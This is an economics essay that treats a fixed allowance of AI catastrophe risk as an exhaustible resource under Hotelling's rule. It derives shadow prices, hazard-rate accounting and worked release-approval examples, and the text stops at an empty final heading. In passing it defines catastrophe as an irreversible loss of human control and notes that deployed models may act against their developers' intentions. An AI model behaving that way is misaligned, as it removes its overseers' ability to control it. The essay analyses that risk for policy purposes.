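# The Shadow Price of a Fixed Allowance of Catastrophic AI Risk under Hotelling's Rule

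## A fixed total of acceptable risk and the economics of exhaustible resources

A risk allowance is a fixed total probability of AI catastrophe that a society will accept over a stated period. Suppose a government set the allowance at ten percentage points between now and 2050. Each release of a more capable model carries some chance of disaster, so it would use up part of the ten points and leave less for later releases, just as extracting oil or copper from a finite deposit leaves less to extract later.

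Hotelling's rule, which dates from 1931, is the central result in the economic theory of how best to spread the use of a fixed stock of a resource over time. Under the rule, the scarcity value of a unit of the resource rises each year at the rate of interest when the stock is used optimally. If the rule carries over to AI, the scarcity value of a percentage point of catastrophe risk should also rise every year, and a release that was worth its risk in 2027 might not be worth the same risk in 2035. No published work appears to apply the rule to a total of AI risk, and this step is less secure than the resource economics, which is standard.

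### Counting catastrophe risk

Whoever sets the allowance decides what counts as a catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator who paces an AI laboratory. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The probabilities of such an event can't simply be added, because it can happen only once. Two releases that each carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe carry a 75 percent chance together, not 100 percent. Gan therefore uses the hazard rate, a tool from models of environmental disasters. It is the chance of catastrophe per month or year, given that none has happened yet.

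Hazard rates add up over time, and their sum is the cumulative hazard, H. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over that year is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, or about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened earlier. The gap between H and the probability widens as H grows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a worked example of AI development at full speed, and Gan converts this into a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

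An allowance is therefore easiest to track in cumulative hazard, H. Ten percentage points of catastrophe probability correspond to an H of about 0.105, and a regulator could subtract the hazard of each release from that figure. Totals this small can also be expressed in percentage points with little error, and one percentage point is a convenient unit of risk.

A release draws on the allowance in two ways, which Gan distinguishes following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance and not on how fast. State hazard is the danger per month of keeping a model in operation, since every month of use gives the model further chances to act against its developers' intentions. To take invented numbers, a model might have a step hazard of 0.01 and a state hazard of 0.001 a month.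 Two years of operation would then add 0.024, more than the release itself, and the total of 0.034 would take about a third of a ten-point allowance. (If the model replaced an older one that would otherwise have stayed in service, only the difference in state hazard would belong on its account.)

Gan points out that slower development spreads the same advance over more months, which leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use keep adding state hazard. An allowance of risk can therefore shrink even in years when nobody releases anything, unlike oil, which stays in a sound reservoir while its owner waits.

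A cap on total risk also differs from a cap on each month's risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly cap, for example 1 percent per company, and Gan calls this type of limit a risk ceiling. A ceiling resets every month, so a company that ran no risk in March cannot take extra risk in April. A company that ran exactly 1 percent every month for five years would comply throughout while reaching a cumulative hazard of 0.6, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. At that rate, it would use up a ten-point allowance in ten and a half months. However, an allowance alone would let a society use all ten points in a week. The allowance can be analysed as an exhaustible resource because risk taken now leaves less for later.

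### Discount rates and shadow prices

A planner needs a discount rate to compare present and future benefits. This is the yearly rate at which benefits count for less the later they arrive, and economists often write it as ρ (rho). At 5 percent, $105 next year is worth the same as $100 today, and $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, and traces discounting to three broad origins. People are impatient, they may never collect the later reward because they die or it perishes, and they judge rewards against a standard that itself changes, as with inflation or economic growth. An AI catastrophe falls under the second origin, since it would stop later benefits from arriving. A calculation that already weights future benefits by the chance of survival must therefore leave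 the danger of catastrophe out of ρ to avoid counting it twice.

The shadow price of the allowance is the benefit society would gain if the allowance were one unit larger. It exists whether or not anyone trades in risk. Suppose a planner with ten points approves the most valuable releases first, and an eleventh point would allow one more release, worth 50 billion dollars net of the expected harm from its risk. The shadow price is then 50 billion dollars per point. If the planner would instead have stopped at eight points because the remaining releases were not worth their danger, an eleventh point would be worth nothing and the shadow price would be zero. Economists say that the limit binds in the first case, which makes the allowance scarce, and is slack in the second.

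### Hotelling's argument

Harold Hotelling, an American statistician and economist, published *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* in 1931. He was answering the conservation movement, which had been strong in the United States between 1890 and 1920. Its supporters argued that private owners, left to themselves, would use up minerals too fast. Gaudet (2007), in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, adds a more theoretical motive, Hotelling's belief that the static economics of his day could not handle a problem in which today's choice changes what is available tomorrow.

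Suppose a barrel of oil sells for 70 dollars and costs 20 dollars to pump, so the owner keeps 50. These 50 dollars are the scarcity rent, the part of the price that exists only because the total is limited. In an ordinary competitive industry, firms would expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled the price, so the last unit would earn no such margin. The oil owner stops sooner because, according to *Evolving Concerns*, a chapter on the history of worries about resource supply, the owner must also count the future profit given up by selling each barrel today as a cost.

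Now suppose money earns 5 percent a year. An owner who sells the barrel and banks the 50 dollars will have 52.50 in a year, so leaving the barrel in the ground is worthwhile only if the owner expects next year's rent to reach 52.50. A machine earns income for its owner while it stands in the factory, but oil in the ground, as Gaudet observes, pays no dividend, so its only return is a rise in value.

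Hotelling's rule results when all owners follow this advice. If they expected a rent of only 51 dollars next year, they would pump more now, which would lower today's price and leave less oil for next year, raising next year's price. If they expected 55 dollars, they would hold oil back, and the two prices would move the other way. The adjustment stops only when the rent grows at 5 percent a year, because then no owner can gain by moving a barrel from one year to another. The rent therefore rises from 50 dollars to 52.50, then to 55.13, and to about 81 dollars after ten years.

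The rent grows at the rate of interest, while the market price rises more slowly. With pumping costs steady at 20 dollars, the price of a barrel goes from 70 to 72.50 dollars in the first year, an increase of 3.6 percent. The rule does not set the initial rent, which depends, as Tannira and Bettencourt note, on how much of the resource there is. If the deposit were twice as large, the rent would start lower and climb at the same 5 percent. By the same reasoning, a society that allowed itself twenty points of risk instead of ten would face a lower shadow price in every year, but that price would rise at the same rate, as long as the larger allowance still binds.

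Hotelling also concluded that competitive owners would extract the resource at the rate that is best for society. According to Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, this holds only if the interest rate equals society's discount rate and there is no market failure, such as harm to third parties or incomplete property rights. The basic model also assumes that owners know the size of the deposit and all future prices and costs, that every unit is of the same quality, and that technology does not change. These assumptions fit AI poorly, because nobody knows how much risk a given release carries, and safety research is a form of technical change that might let the same release use up less of the allowance.

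Part of the idea is older than Hotelling. *Rent under the Assumption of Exhaustibility* (Gray, 1914) studied the effect of the interest rate on how intensively an owner works an exhaustible resource. Gray looked at a single mine and took prices as given, while Hotelling explained the prices of a whole market. Gray's problem is in one respect closer to that of a risk allowance, because it involves one decision-maker with a fixed stock and does not require trade among owners.

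Neither article had much influence at first. Hotelling later said, according to Gaudet, that the *Economic Journal* had rejected his paper because the mathematics was too difficult. Economists began to study it seriously only in the 1970s, after the book *Limits to Growth* and the 1973 oil embargo had made scarcity a public concern.

### From a deposit to an allowance

The parts of the oil problem map onto the risk problem as follows.

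| Oil | AI catastrophe risk |
|---|---|
| Deposit in the ground | Risk allowance |
| One barrel | One percentage point of catastrophe probability |
| Extraction | Risk incurred by releasing and operating models |
| Cost of pumping a barrel | Harm to be expected from a point of risk, limit or no limit |
| Scarcity rent | Shadow price of the allowance |
| Interest rate | Discount rate, ρ |
| Owner | Planner or regulator |

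With these substitutions, the planner can reason much as the oil owner does, with a comparison of net benefits across years taking the place of the owners' trading. Suppose the least valuable release approved this year brings a net benefit of 50 billion dollars per point of risk, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Saving a point for next year makes sense only if it would bring at least 52.5 billion then. If the planner expects 60 billion, they have approved too much this year and should delay some release. If they expect 51 billion, they should approve more now. Moving points from one year to the other closes the gap, because the planner approves the most valuable releases in each year first. Once the net benefit of the last point grows at 5 percent a year, the planner gains nothing by moving risk between years.

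The row for pumping costs corresponds to the expected harm from a point of risk, which might end in catastrophe whether or not society sets a limit. The shadow price is added to that harm, so a release is worthwhile only if its benefits cover both. This is also why a planner might not use the whole allowance. Livernois notes that economists do not expect the world to pump its last barrel of oil, because extraction will stop when the next barrel costs more than anyone will pay, and the scarcity rent will then be zero. Similarly, a planner will leave the remaining points unused if further releases are not worth their expected harm. The allowance is then slack, its shadow price is zero, and Hotelling's rule does not affect the planner's decisions.

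The analogy with exhaustible resources first fails on ownership. An oil owner who sells too early loses money, and the hope of avoiding that loss keeps the rent on its path. Nobody owns catastrophe probability. A company that releases a model early takes most of the commercial benefit, while the points it uses come out of a total that belongs to everyone, including rivals and people not yet born. The company has no reason to save a point for a better release in 2035, because somebody else may well have used it by then. It is like a driller whose neighbours have wells into the same reservoir. As Livernois explains, Hotelling's case for leaving the matter to the market no longer holds under certain failures, including incomplete property rights.

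The literature on minerals can use "scarcity rent" and "shadow price" interchangeably because a working market turns the shadow price into a rent, which anyone can calculate by subtracting the cost of pumping oil from its price. An allowance of AI risk has no market price, so a planner would have to calculate its shadow price, which would affect companies' behaviour only if some institution charged for risk or issued tradable contracts in it. That institution would also need a way to measure the risk, which is harder than counting barrels of oil because a model's hazard is an estimate. Even the simpler monthly ceiling that Gan studies depends on third-party assessment.

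## Deriving the price path of a unit of risk

A planner can derive the shadow price of the allowance from the benefits of the releases that use it up. The equations below for an AI allowance are derived from standard theory, while the published findings come from related problems, such as carbon budgets and oil that a government may confiscate.

### Moving a sliver of risk between two dates

Suppose the planner has drawn up a schedule for spending the whole allowance. The last point of risk spent in 2028 would bring 50 billion dollars, and the last point spent in 2031 would bring 60 billion, both net of expected harm. If the planner moved a thousandth of a point from 2028 to 2031, society would give up 50 million dollars in 2028 and get 60 million in 2031. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the later sum is worth about 52 million in 2028, so the move would gain about 2 million and the original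 schedule was not the best available.

The sliver has to be small because each move narrows the gap between the two years. The gain reaches zero when a point in 2031 is worth about 1.16 times as much as a point in 2028, which is three years of growth at 5 percent. The same holds for any two dates on which the planner spends some risk. (On a date with no spending there is nothing to take away, so the benefit of a first sliver can lie below the path. Real releases are also indivisible, and an actual schedule could only approximate this one.)

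Tannira and Bettencourt show that if a schedule passes every two-date test, rearranging risk across many dates at once cannot improve it. Any small change that keeps the total the same is a combination of two-date moves, so if none of those moves gains anything, neither does the combination.

They reach Hotelling's rule from a more general rule about waiting. Someone who can collect a reward once should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and collect it when the two rates become equal. A reward that starts from nothing and grows by the same amount every year has a growth rate of 1/t after t years, so at a discount rate of 5 percent the best time to collect it is after 20 years. Matters change if the owner can divide the stock and each further unit used at one time brings less than the unit before. Cashing in everything at one moment would then be wasteful. The owner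 does better to spread the stock out until a unit has the same discounted value at every date, and this requires that

growth of the marginal reward + growth of the unit held = discount rate.

Unconsumed capital produces more capital, so the second term is positive and the marginal reward can rise more slowly than the discount rate, or even fall. Oil in the ground doesn't grow or perish, so the second term is zero and the marginal reward must rise at the discount rate, which is Hotelling's rule.

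An unspent point of AI risk is like the barrel in this respect, even though models already in operation keep using up the allowance in years without releases. The amount they use doesn't depend on how much the planner has saved, so it isn't a percentage loss on each saved point. It leaves less risk to allocate, which raises the price at every date but doesn't change the price's growth rate.

### The optimisation

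The swap argument gives the growth of the price but not its level, for which the planner needs the full optimisation. Let h(t) be the risk spent per year at time t, in percentage points, and let U(h, t) be the yearly benefit from spending it, net of expected harm. Over a period of T years, the planner chooses h to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) U(h, t) dt, subject to ∫ h dt ≤ B,

where B is the allowance and both integrals run from 0 to T. The factor e^(−ρt) is the discounting, compounded continuously.

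The usual method is to attach a price p0 to the allowance. The planner proceeds as if every point cost p0 in today's money, and p0 adjusts until the schedule uses exactly B points. One price serves for all dates because a point takes the same amount out of the total whenever the planner spends it. At each date the planner then increases h until the discounted benefit of a little more risk equals p0. Multiplying both sides by e^(ρt) gives

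∂U/∂h = p0 e^(ρt).

The left side is the marginal benefit, the benefit per point of the last small amount of risk. On the right, ρ sets how fast the price grows, and B sets its starting value, p0. If the limit does not bind, p0 is zero. Besides scarcity rent and shadow price, Livernois lists royalty, marginal user cost and "costate variable", the term in optimal control theory, as names for the quantity on the right.

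### A ten-year example

As an example of a full price path, suppose the marginal benefit is A/h, so doubling the risk used each year halves it. Let A be 10 billion dollars a year. If the planner uses 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, additional risk is worth 100 billion dollars per point. The allowance is one percentage point, the period is ten years and ρ is 5 percent.

Setting A/h equal to p0 e^(ρt) gives h(t) = (A/p0) e^(−ρt), so risk use falls at 5 percent a year. Total use over ten years is (A/p0) × (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.05, or about 7.87 × A/p0, which must equal the allowance of one point. A/p0 is therefore 0.127, and the initial price p0 is about 79 billion dollars per point. Risk use starts at 0.127 points a year and ends at 0.077, and the planner uses 56 percent of the allowance in the first five years. With an allowance of two points, risk use would be twice as high at every date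 and the price half as high.

Spending falls in this example only because of discounting, since releases are assumed to be equally useful in every year. That assumption fits AI poorly, because most people expect later models to be more valuable. If A grows at a rate g from an initial value A0, the same steps give h(t) = (A0/p0) e^((g−ρ)t), so spending changes at the rate g − ρ. At g = 5 percent, the planner spends the same amount every year. At g = 8 percent, spending rises by 3 percent a year, and the planner uses only 46 percent of the allowance in the first half of the period.

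| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk spending, constant benefits (points a year) | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Price, constant benefits (billion dollars per point) | 79 | 101 | 130 |
| Risk spending, benefits growing at 8 percent (points a year) | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| Price, benefits growing at 8 percent (billion dollars per point) | 117 | 150 | 192 |

The price grows at 5 percent in both cases, but growing benefits make it 48 percent higher from the first day, because a point of risk used now is no longer available for a better use later. A planner who expects much better models in the 2030s should therefore require more benefit from releases in the 2020s.

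How strongly risk spending responds to its price depends on how quickly marginal benefits fall. *Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches* (van der Ploeg, 2017) uses an oil demand curve with constant elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price changes by one percent. In that model, the oil price rises at the interest rate and extraction falls at the interest rate times the elasticity. The A/h curve has an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of two and constant benefits, risk spending would fall at 10 percent a year instead of 5. The elasticity would be this high if many releases had similar value, so that the planner could take much of the risk earlier without resorting to poor releases.

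Timing matters little in the example with constant benefits. A planner who ignored the rule and used 0.1 points every year would lose about 0.8 billion dollars in present value, roughly the same as from losing one percent of the allowance. So a mistake in the size of the allowance could easily cost more than a mistake in its timing, at least if benefits change slowly and the discount rate is moderate.

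Two of the assumptions are probably unrealistic. A marginal benefit of A/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the planner always takes some risk and the allowance always binds. The example also treats any allowance left after ten years as worthless, which encourages the planner to use it all. If the unused allowance could be carried into a further period, the initial price would be higher.

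### The charge of logical inconsistency

Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023), in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*, argue that economists should stop treating the result as a rule. They make separate objections to Hotelling's competitive market and to his social planner.

The market derivation begins with a company that takes the price path as given and looks for the most profitable extraction schedule. Unless the price grows exactly at the interest rate, the company wants either to sell everything at once or to wait until the end. At that rate, every schedule is equally profitable, so sellers have no particular reason to supply anything in any given year. The setup also specifies nothing about the buyers.

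The account of the single company is correct, but the market still has a solution because buyers determine how much oil is sold each year. Tannira and Bettencourt represent buyers with a demand curve, which gives the quantity they want at each price. A path of prices therefore implies a path of quantities, and the initial price is the one at which those quantities add up to the deposit. Sellers are indifferent about timing, so they are willing to supply what buyers want. The theory doesn't determine which owner sells in which year, but the price path doesn't depend on that. A planner of AI risk doesn't face this difficulty, because with diminishing benefits there is exactly one best schedule, as in the ten-year example.

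The objection to the planner is stronger. A planner who decides how fast a society extracts a resource also shapes the society's economic development, and so its later demand for the resource. Hotelling's fixed demand curve leaves out this effect, as does the function U(h, t). The omission may be more serious for AI than for copper, because a model that a company releases in 2027 might speed up the research behind its 2030 model.

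It can be added, however. If the benefits at each date also depend on how much risk society has already taken, the condition for the best schedule becomes

∂U/∂h + present value of the effects on later benefits = p0 e^(ρt).

The planner has to add what the 2027 release contributes to later releases to its immediate benefit, or subtract what it takes away from them. The resulting sum grows at rate ρ, but the immediate benefit alone doesn't have to. Khabarov and colleagues report an equivalent result for oil. They agree that the resource's shadow price still grows exponentially at a constant rate in a fuller model by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, which includes economic development.

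Their remaining complaint is that nobody ever pays this shadow price. The planner can't buy more of a strictly limited resource, so they see the price as only a technical aid for finding the schedule, with no economic meaning. That is a fair warning against reading market prices off a planner's problem. But a government chooses the size of a risk allowance, so the value of one more point is directly relevant to its decision. The shadow price also allows the planner to delegate. An official who knows the current price can judge a single release by comparing its benefit per point with that price, without redrawing the schedule for the whole decade. The derivation is therefore consistent for a planner.

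### Adding survival

So far the planner has deducted expected harm as if it were an ordinary cost. A catastrophe does its damage mainly by cutting off later benefits, though, and how much there is to cut off depends on the rest of the schedule. So let u(h, t) be the benefits that society enjoys each year until a catastrophe happens, with no deduction for risk. This includes everything that a catastrophe would end, whether or not it has anything to do with AI. The hazard rate h is now a plain number, with 0.01 a year corresponding to one point a year, and H is again the cumulative hazard. Society survives to enjoy the benefits of time t with probability e^(−H), and the planner maximises

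∫ e^(−ρt) e^(−H(t)) u(h, t) dt, subject to H(T) ≤ B.

Let W(t, b) stand for the best value that the planner can achieve from time t onward if no catastrophe has happened yet and an amount b of the allowance is left. Along the best schedule,

ρW = u + ∂W/∂t − hW − h ∂W/∂b.

The left side is the return that the discount rate requires on W. The right side shows where the return comes from. Society enjoys u, and the value of the future changes as time passes. Against this stand the expected loss from a catastrophe, which is hW, and the loss from having less of the allowance left. The planner raises h until a little more of it adds as much to u as it costs through the last two terms:

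∂u/∂h = W + ∂W/∂b = V(t) + M(t).

V is the continuation value, the discounted value of everything that follows if society has survived so far. M is the scarcity rent. The price of a unit of risk includes V because the risk may end the future, and M because it uses up allowance that other releases could have used. V corresponds to the cost of pumping a barrel of oil and M to the owner's rent, so M is positive only if the allowance binds.

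If something of value would remain after a catastrophe, V should count only the value lost. This matters for Gan's definition, because people might live on after an irreversible loss of human control. Adjusting V in this way does not affect the growth of M.

Environmental economists have long studied the part of the price that comes from V. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, considered a society that consumes nuclear energy and builds up radioactive waste, which causes a disaster if it exceeds an unknown threshold. At the optimum, the expected gain from one more unit of energy today equals the future welfare lost by using it. This is the condition above without M, because Cropper set no limit on the total probability of disaster.

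Another model in the same article is even closer to the AI problem. Society uses up a resource without knowing how much of it there is, and once the resource runs out, welfare drops to zero for good. The chance that it hasn't run out yet depends on the total extracted so far, and the planner treats this chance as an additional discount factor. If the unknown stock follows an exponential distribution, the chance is exactly e^(−H), with cumulative extraction replacing cumulative hazard. Cropper found that uncertainty about the stock can make it optimal to increase consumption over time, whereas with a known stock and a positive discount rate, optimal consumption always declines. Uncertainty can also make society deplete the resource faster. So although risk spending falls in the first ten-year path, it doesn't have to fall in every problem where catastrophe ends everything.

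### How fast the scarcity rent grows

Along the best schedule, M grows at the rate ρ + h. The swap argument explains why. A small amount of risk saved for next year is useful only if society survives to use it, so its value must grow enough to make up for both the delay, at the rate ρ, and the chance h that a catastrophe comes first. With a discount rate of 5 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a month, or 12 percent a year, the scarcity rent grows at about 17 percent a year.

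An oil owner who fears confiscation is in a similar position. Van der Ploeg's oil model assumes a constant chance per year that a new government will start to tax away the revenue. While that threat lasts, the owner pumps faster than under Hotelling's rule. When the tax arrives, extraction drops, the oil price jumps, and the scarcity rent then rises at the interest rate alone. If the tax takes everything, the model implies that the rent before the tax grows at the interest rate plus the hazard, as M does. For the stock to run out at the same time, a steeper path must start lower, so the threat brings extraction forward.

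The comparison is imperfect because the oil owner's risk of confiscation doesn't depend on how fast the owner pumps, whereas the AI planner creates the hazard by spending risk. This is why V appears in the planner's price. The planner also has no calmer period after a catastrophe.

A growth rate of 17 percent couldn't last long, since a hazard of 1 percent a month uses up a ten-point allowance within a year. The total effect of survival on the rent depends only on the size of the allowance, not on when society takes the risk. Between the first and the last day, M grows by a factor of e^(ρT + B), and e^B is one divided by the chance of surviving the whole period. For an allowance of ten points, e^B is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Over ten years, discounting alone raises the rent by 65 percent, and survival raises it by a further 11 percent. The survival correction becomes large only for allowances so large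 that few people would defend them.

The rent grows at ρ + h as long as no catastrophe has occurred. Someone who plans from the start should weight the later rent by the chance that anyone will be there to face it, and this weighted rent grows at exactly ρ, Hotelling's original rate.

### How fast the whole price grows

The continuation value follows a different path:

dV/dt = (ρ + h)V − u.

V works like the value of an asset that pays a dividend. The benefits u supply part of the required return, ρ + h, and a rise in V must supply the rest. The same equation appears in the biological theory of reproductive value, which is the number of later offspring that an animal of a given age can expect, discounted for population growth. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the growth rate of reproductive value, plus current births divided by reproductive value, always equals population growth plus mortality.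 Births correspond to u, mortality to the hazard rate h, and population growth to ρ.

Adding the two parts gives the growth rate of the whole price of a unit of risk:

ρ + h − u/(V + M).

To take invented numbers, suppose that a catastrophe would end benefits worth 1 trillion dollars a year, the hazard is 0.01 a year, and ρ is 5 percent. Let V be 20 trillion dollars and M 5 trillion, so that a percentage point of risk costs 200 billion dollars through V and 50 billion through M. V would be far larger if a catastrophe would end the whole economy. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.05 + 0.01 − 1/25, or 2 percent a year, even though M is growing at 6 percent.

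The difference arises because postponing risk makes the intervening year safer, while oil left in the ground earns its owner nothing in the meantime. A point of risk is priced at 250 billion dollars, so the planner needs a 6 percent return, or 15 billion, to delay it by a year. The delay lowers the chance of catastrophe during that year by one percentage point, which is worth one percent of 1 trillion dollars, or 10 billion. The price therefore only has to rise by the remaining 5 billion, to 255 billion.

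The whole price therefore rises more slowly than the discount rate whenever the hazard rate is smaller than u/(V + M). It can even fall if V is shrinking, either because the best years have passed or because the end of the period is near. In the example, Hotelling's rule describes the smaller but faster-growing part of the price, M, which makes up a fifth of the total at first. If V kept growing at its initial rate of 1 percent and M at its initial 6 percent, M would make up 29 percent after ten years.

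### Extinction risk in the discount rate

Putting the hazard rate next to ρ raises the question of whether extinction risk belongs in the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Paradox of Doom* how different decision-makers should discount the future if each person faces a constant risk of dying and humanity faces a constant risk of extinction. A selfish individual discounts for both risks in the same way, because either can prevent later consumption. For a family line or a planner who cares about descendants, births make up for individual deaths. If the population is constant, the family line discounts only for the risk of extinction, and so does the planner in the long run.

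This supports the expression ρ + h. A planner with a constant population should add the hazard that would end everyone's benefits, but not the ordinary mortality that new births offset. Growiec and Prettner leave out every other reason for discounting, so extinction risk is their planner's only source of impatience. In the allowance problem, the planner adds that risk to ρ, which they say macroeconomic models typically set at around 5 percent a year. Any part of that 5 percent that reflects fear of catastrophe has to be subtracted before adding h.

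They also draw the gloomier conclusion that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become more impatient and find investments that would prevent it less attractive. A version of this effect appears in V, where a higher risk of extinction from other causes lowers the expected harm from AI risk. If benefits grow at a steady rate g and the hazard is constant over a long future, V equals u/(ρ + h − g). With growth of 1 percent and the other numbers as before, this is 20 trillion dollars. Adding a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war, reduces V to 16.7 trillion dollars and the expected harm from a point of AI risk from 200 billion to 167 billion dollars.

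But Growiec and Prettner treat the extinction risk as given, whereas the planner of an allowance chooses part of it. The loss V from each unit of risk the planner adds shrinks as other dangers grow, but stays positive as long as there is a future worth having. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to lower the risk, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities. An allowance that people believed in would fall under the same exception. A binding allowance also fixes the total, so greater impatience would move AI risk to earlier dates without adding to it.

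### The same split in carbon prices

*The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) derives a carbon price with the same two parts. The planner first decides how likely the world must be to stay below a temperature limit, which determines how much carbon dioxide it may still emit. For a limit of 2 °C, accepting a one-in-three chance of overshooting allows 1,228 billion tonnes from 2015 onward, a 10 percent chance allows 994 billion, and a 1 percent chance allows 766 billion. The discount rate does not affect the size of this budget, but it does affect how the planner then spreads it over time.

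The resulting carbon price is the sum of the damage that a tonne does to future production and a charge for the scarcity of the budget. Damage in the model is proportional to world output, so the damage part grows at the same rate as output, 2 percent a year. The scarcity charge grows at the real interest rate, which is 4.4 percent under the model's assumptions. V behaves like the damage part, since it grows at the same rate as the benefits when growth is steady and the hazard is constant. M behaves like the scarcity charge, except that its growth rate includes an extra h to cover the chance of not surviving. The carbon price has no such term because climate change in this model lowers production but never ends it.

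van der Ploeg also examined what happens if policymakers leave out one of the parts. Without the damage part, the carbon price rises faster, and without the scarcity charge it rises more slowly. Some might prefer to drop the budget and raise the damage estimate until emissions stay within the limit anyway. The carbon price then starts higher and rises less steeply. Something similar should hold for AI. A regulator who exaggerated the harm of a catastrophe, instead of setting an allowance, could arrive at the same total risk, but would be too strict with early releases and too lenient with later ones.

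## What the rule asks of earlier and later releases

The equations for the price path assume that a planner can spend risk in any amount on any day. Most decisions about AI models are a plain yes or no, because a company either releases a model or holds it back. The price path still gives a test for them. A release at time t is worth its share of the allowance if

benefit / risk > p0 e^(ρt).

The right side is the hurdle ratio, the minimum benefit per unit of risk at which a release qualifies. The benefit is the value of everything the release brings, net of expected harm, measured at the date of release. With an allowance of one percentage point, correcting for survival would raise the hurdle ratio by at most about one percent. The test follows from standard theory, but the numbers below are invented.

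### Four releases and one point of risk

Suppose the allowance is one percentage point, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the planner expects four releases over six years. Together they would use 1.3 points, so the planner has to reject at least one. The planner sets a starting price of 183 billion dollars per point.

| Release | Year | Benefit (billion dollars) | Risk (points) | Benefit per point | Hurdle ratio | Decision |
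|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 0.3 | 200 | 183 | Approve |
| B | 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 250 | 202 | Approve |
| C | 4 | 66 | 0.3 | 220 | 224 | Reject |
| D | 6 | 75 | 0.3 | 250 | 247 | Approve |

A, B and D pass and use exactly one point. C offers 220 billion dollars per point, more than A's 200 billion, but it fails because its benefits arrive four years later and have a present value of 180 billion per point.

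No other selection does better. At this price, A, B and D are each worth more than their risk costs, and C is worth less, so any other selection has a smaller surplus over the cost of its risk. Taking more risk can't make up the difference, because A, B and D already use the whole allowance. Their benefits have a present value of 206 billion dollars. A planner who approved releases in order of arrival would get 204.5 billion from A, B and C, and one who applied a constant hurdle of 210 would get 200 billion from B, C and D.

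The present values of C and D are 180 and 185 billion dollars per point, so any starting price between those figures gives the same decisions. The range is narrow, and if D turned out to be worth 72 billion dollars instead of 75, C would have been the better choice. An official can apply the test to C in year 4 without knowing anything about D, but whoever sets the price has to forecast D. The company behind C will be told to wait for the sake of a model nobody has built yet.

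### Releases that do not fit the allowance

The test worked because three releases happened to add up to one point. If the allowance is 0.9 points instead, the best selection is A, C and D, which uses the full allowance and brings 170 billion dollars in present value. B uses so much of the allowance that only one other release fits with it, and the best such pair, A and B, brings 150 billion.

No starting price would lead a planner to approve A, C and D without B. Of the four releases, B has the highest benefit per point of risk, even in present value, so any price low enough for the other three is also low enough for B. At a starting price of 190 billion, the planner approves A and B and leaves 0.2 points of the allowance unused. At 183 billion, the planner approves A, B and D and exceeds the allowance.

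Releases under an allowance combine two cases that Tannira and Bettencourt treat separately, because each release is indivisible but all draw on one divisible stock of risk. A price allows each release to be decided separately only if the releases fit the stock closely enough.

If the planner approves releases in order of present value per point and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, the loss cannot exceed the value of that release. This would hardly matter with hundreds of small releases, but it might with a handful of frontier models, and the planner should then compare whole selections instead of relying on a price.

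Companies could also make their releases more divisible, for example by serving fewer customers or by leaving out the most dangerous capabilities. If D came in a version with two thirds of the risk and two thirds of the benefit, the planner could approve that version along with A and B. Together they would use exactly 0.9 points and bring $187.5 billion, more than A, C and the full version of D would bring together.

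Indivisible releases also make it harder to infer the value of a larger allowance from the price. With an allowance of one point, the hurdle starts at 183 billion dollars per point, yet an extra tenth of a point would be worth nothing because no further release fits into it. An extra 0.3 points would admit C and be worth 54 billion dollars. A government considering a larger allowance should therefore check which additional releases it would admit.

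### Why a rising price is no reason to hurry

A unit of risk costs the same in present value at every date, so the rising hurdle is not a reason for companies to release their models sooner. The hurdle rises from 183 to 247 billion dollars per point in six years, so a release that uses 0.3 points costs 55 billion dollars' worth of allowance in year 0 and 74 billion in year 6. At 5 percent, 74 billion dollars in six years is worth 55 billion today.

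Delaying a release doesn't by itself save any of the allowance. The release uses its 0.3 points whenever it happens, unless it becomes safer in the meantime or operates for less time. The argument for releasing early is that people prefer to have the benefits sooner.

To compare the two sides, let b(t) be the benefit of a release at time t and r(t) its risk. Its surplus in present value is

e^(−ρt) b(t) − p0 r(t).

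Waiting a little longer increases this surplus if

p0 e^(ρt) × yearly fall in risk > ρb − yearly growth in benefit.

The left side is the value of the allowance saved by waiting a year, and the right side is the benefit lost over that year. With a price of 183 billion dollars per point, a constant benefit of 100 billion dollars and a discount rate of 5 percent, waiting a year costs 5 billion dollars. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 5/183, or about 0.027, points a year. For a release with a risk of 0.4 points, that is about 7 percent a year.

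The rising price strengthens the case for waiting in later years. Once the price reaches 247 billion, a fall in risk of only 0.020 points a year is enough to justify delaying the same release, because each point saved is worth more.

The condition is also easier to meet for weak releases than for strong ones. If a release only just clears the hurdle, its benefit equals the cost of its risk, and waiting is better if the risk falls by more than 5 percent a year. If its ratio of benefit to risk is twice the hurdle, the risk has to fall by more than 10 percent a year. A planner should therefore be more willing to postpone a marginal product than a major medical advance with the same risk.

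These thresholds leave out expected harm, which also shrinks when a release becomes safer. If each point of risk adds 200 billion dollars in expected harm, avoiding a point is worth 383 billion in total, and a fall in risk of 0.013 points a year is enough to justify waiting.

### How long to wait

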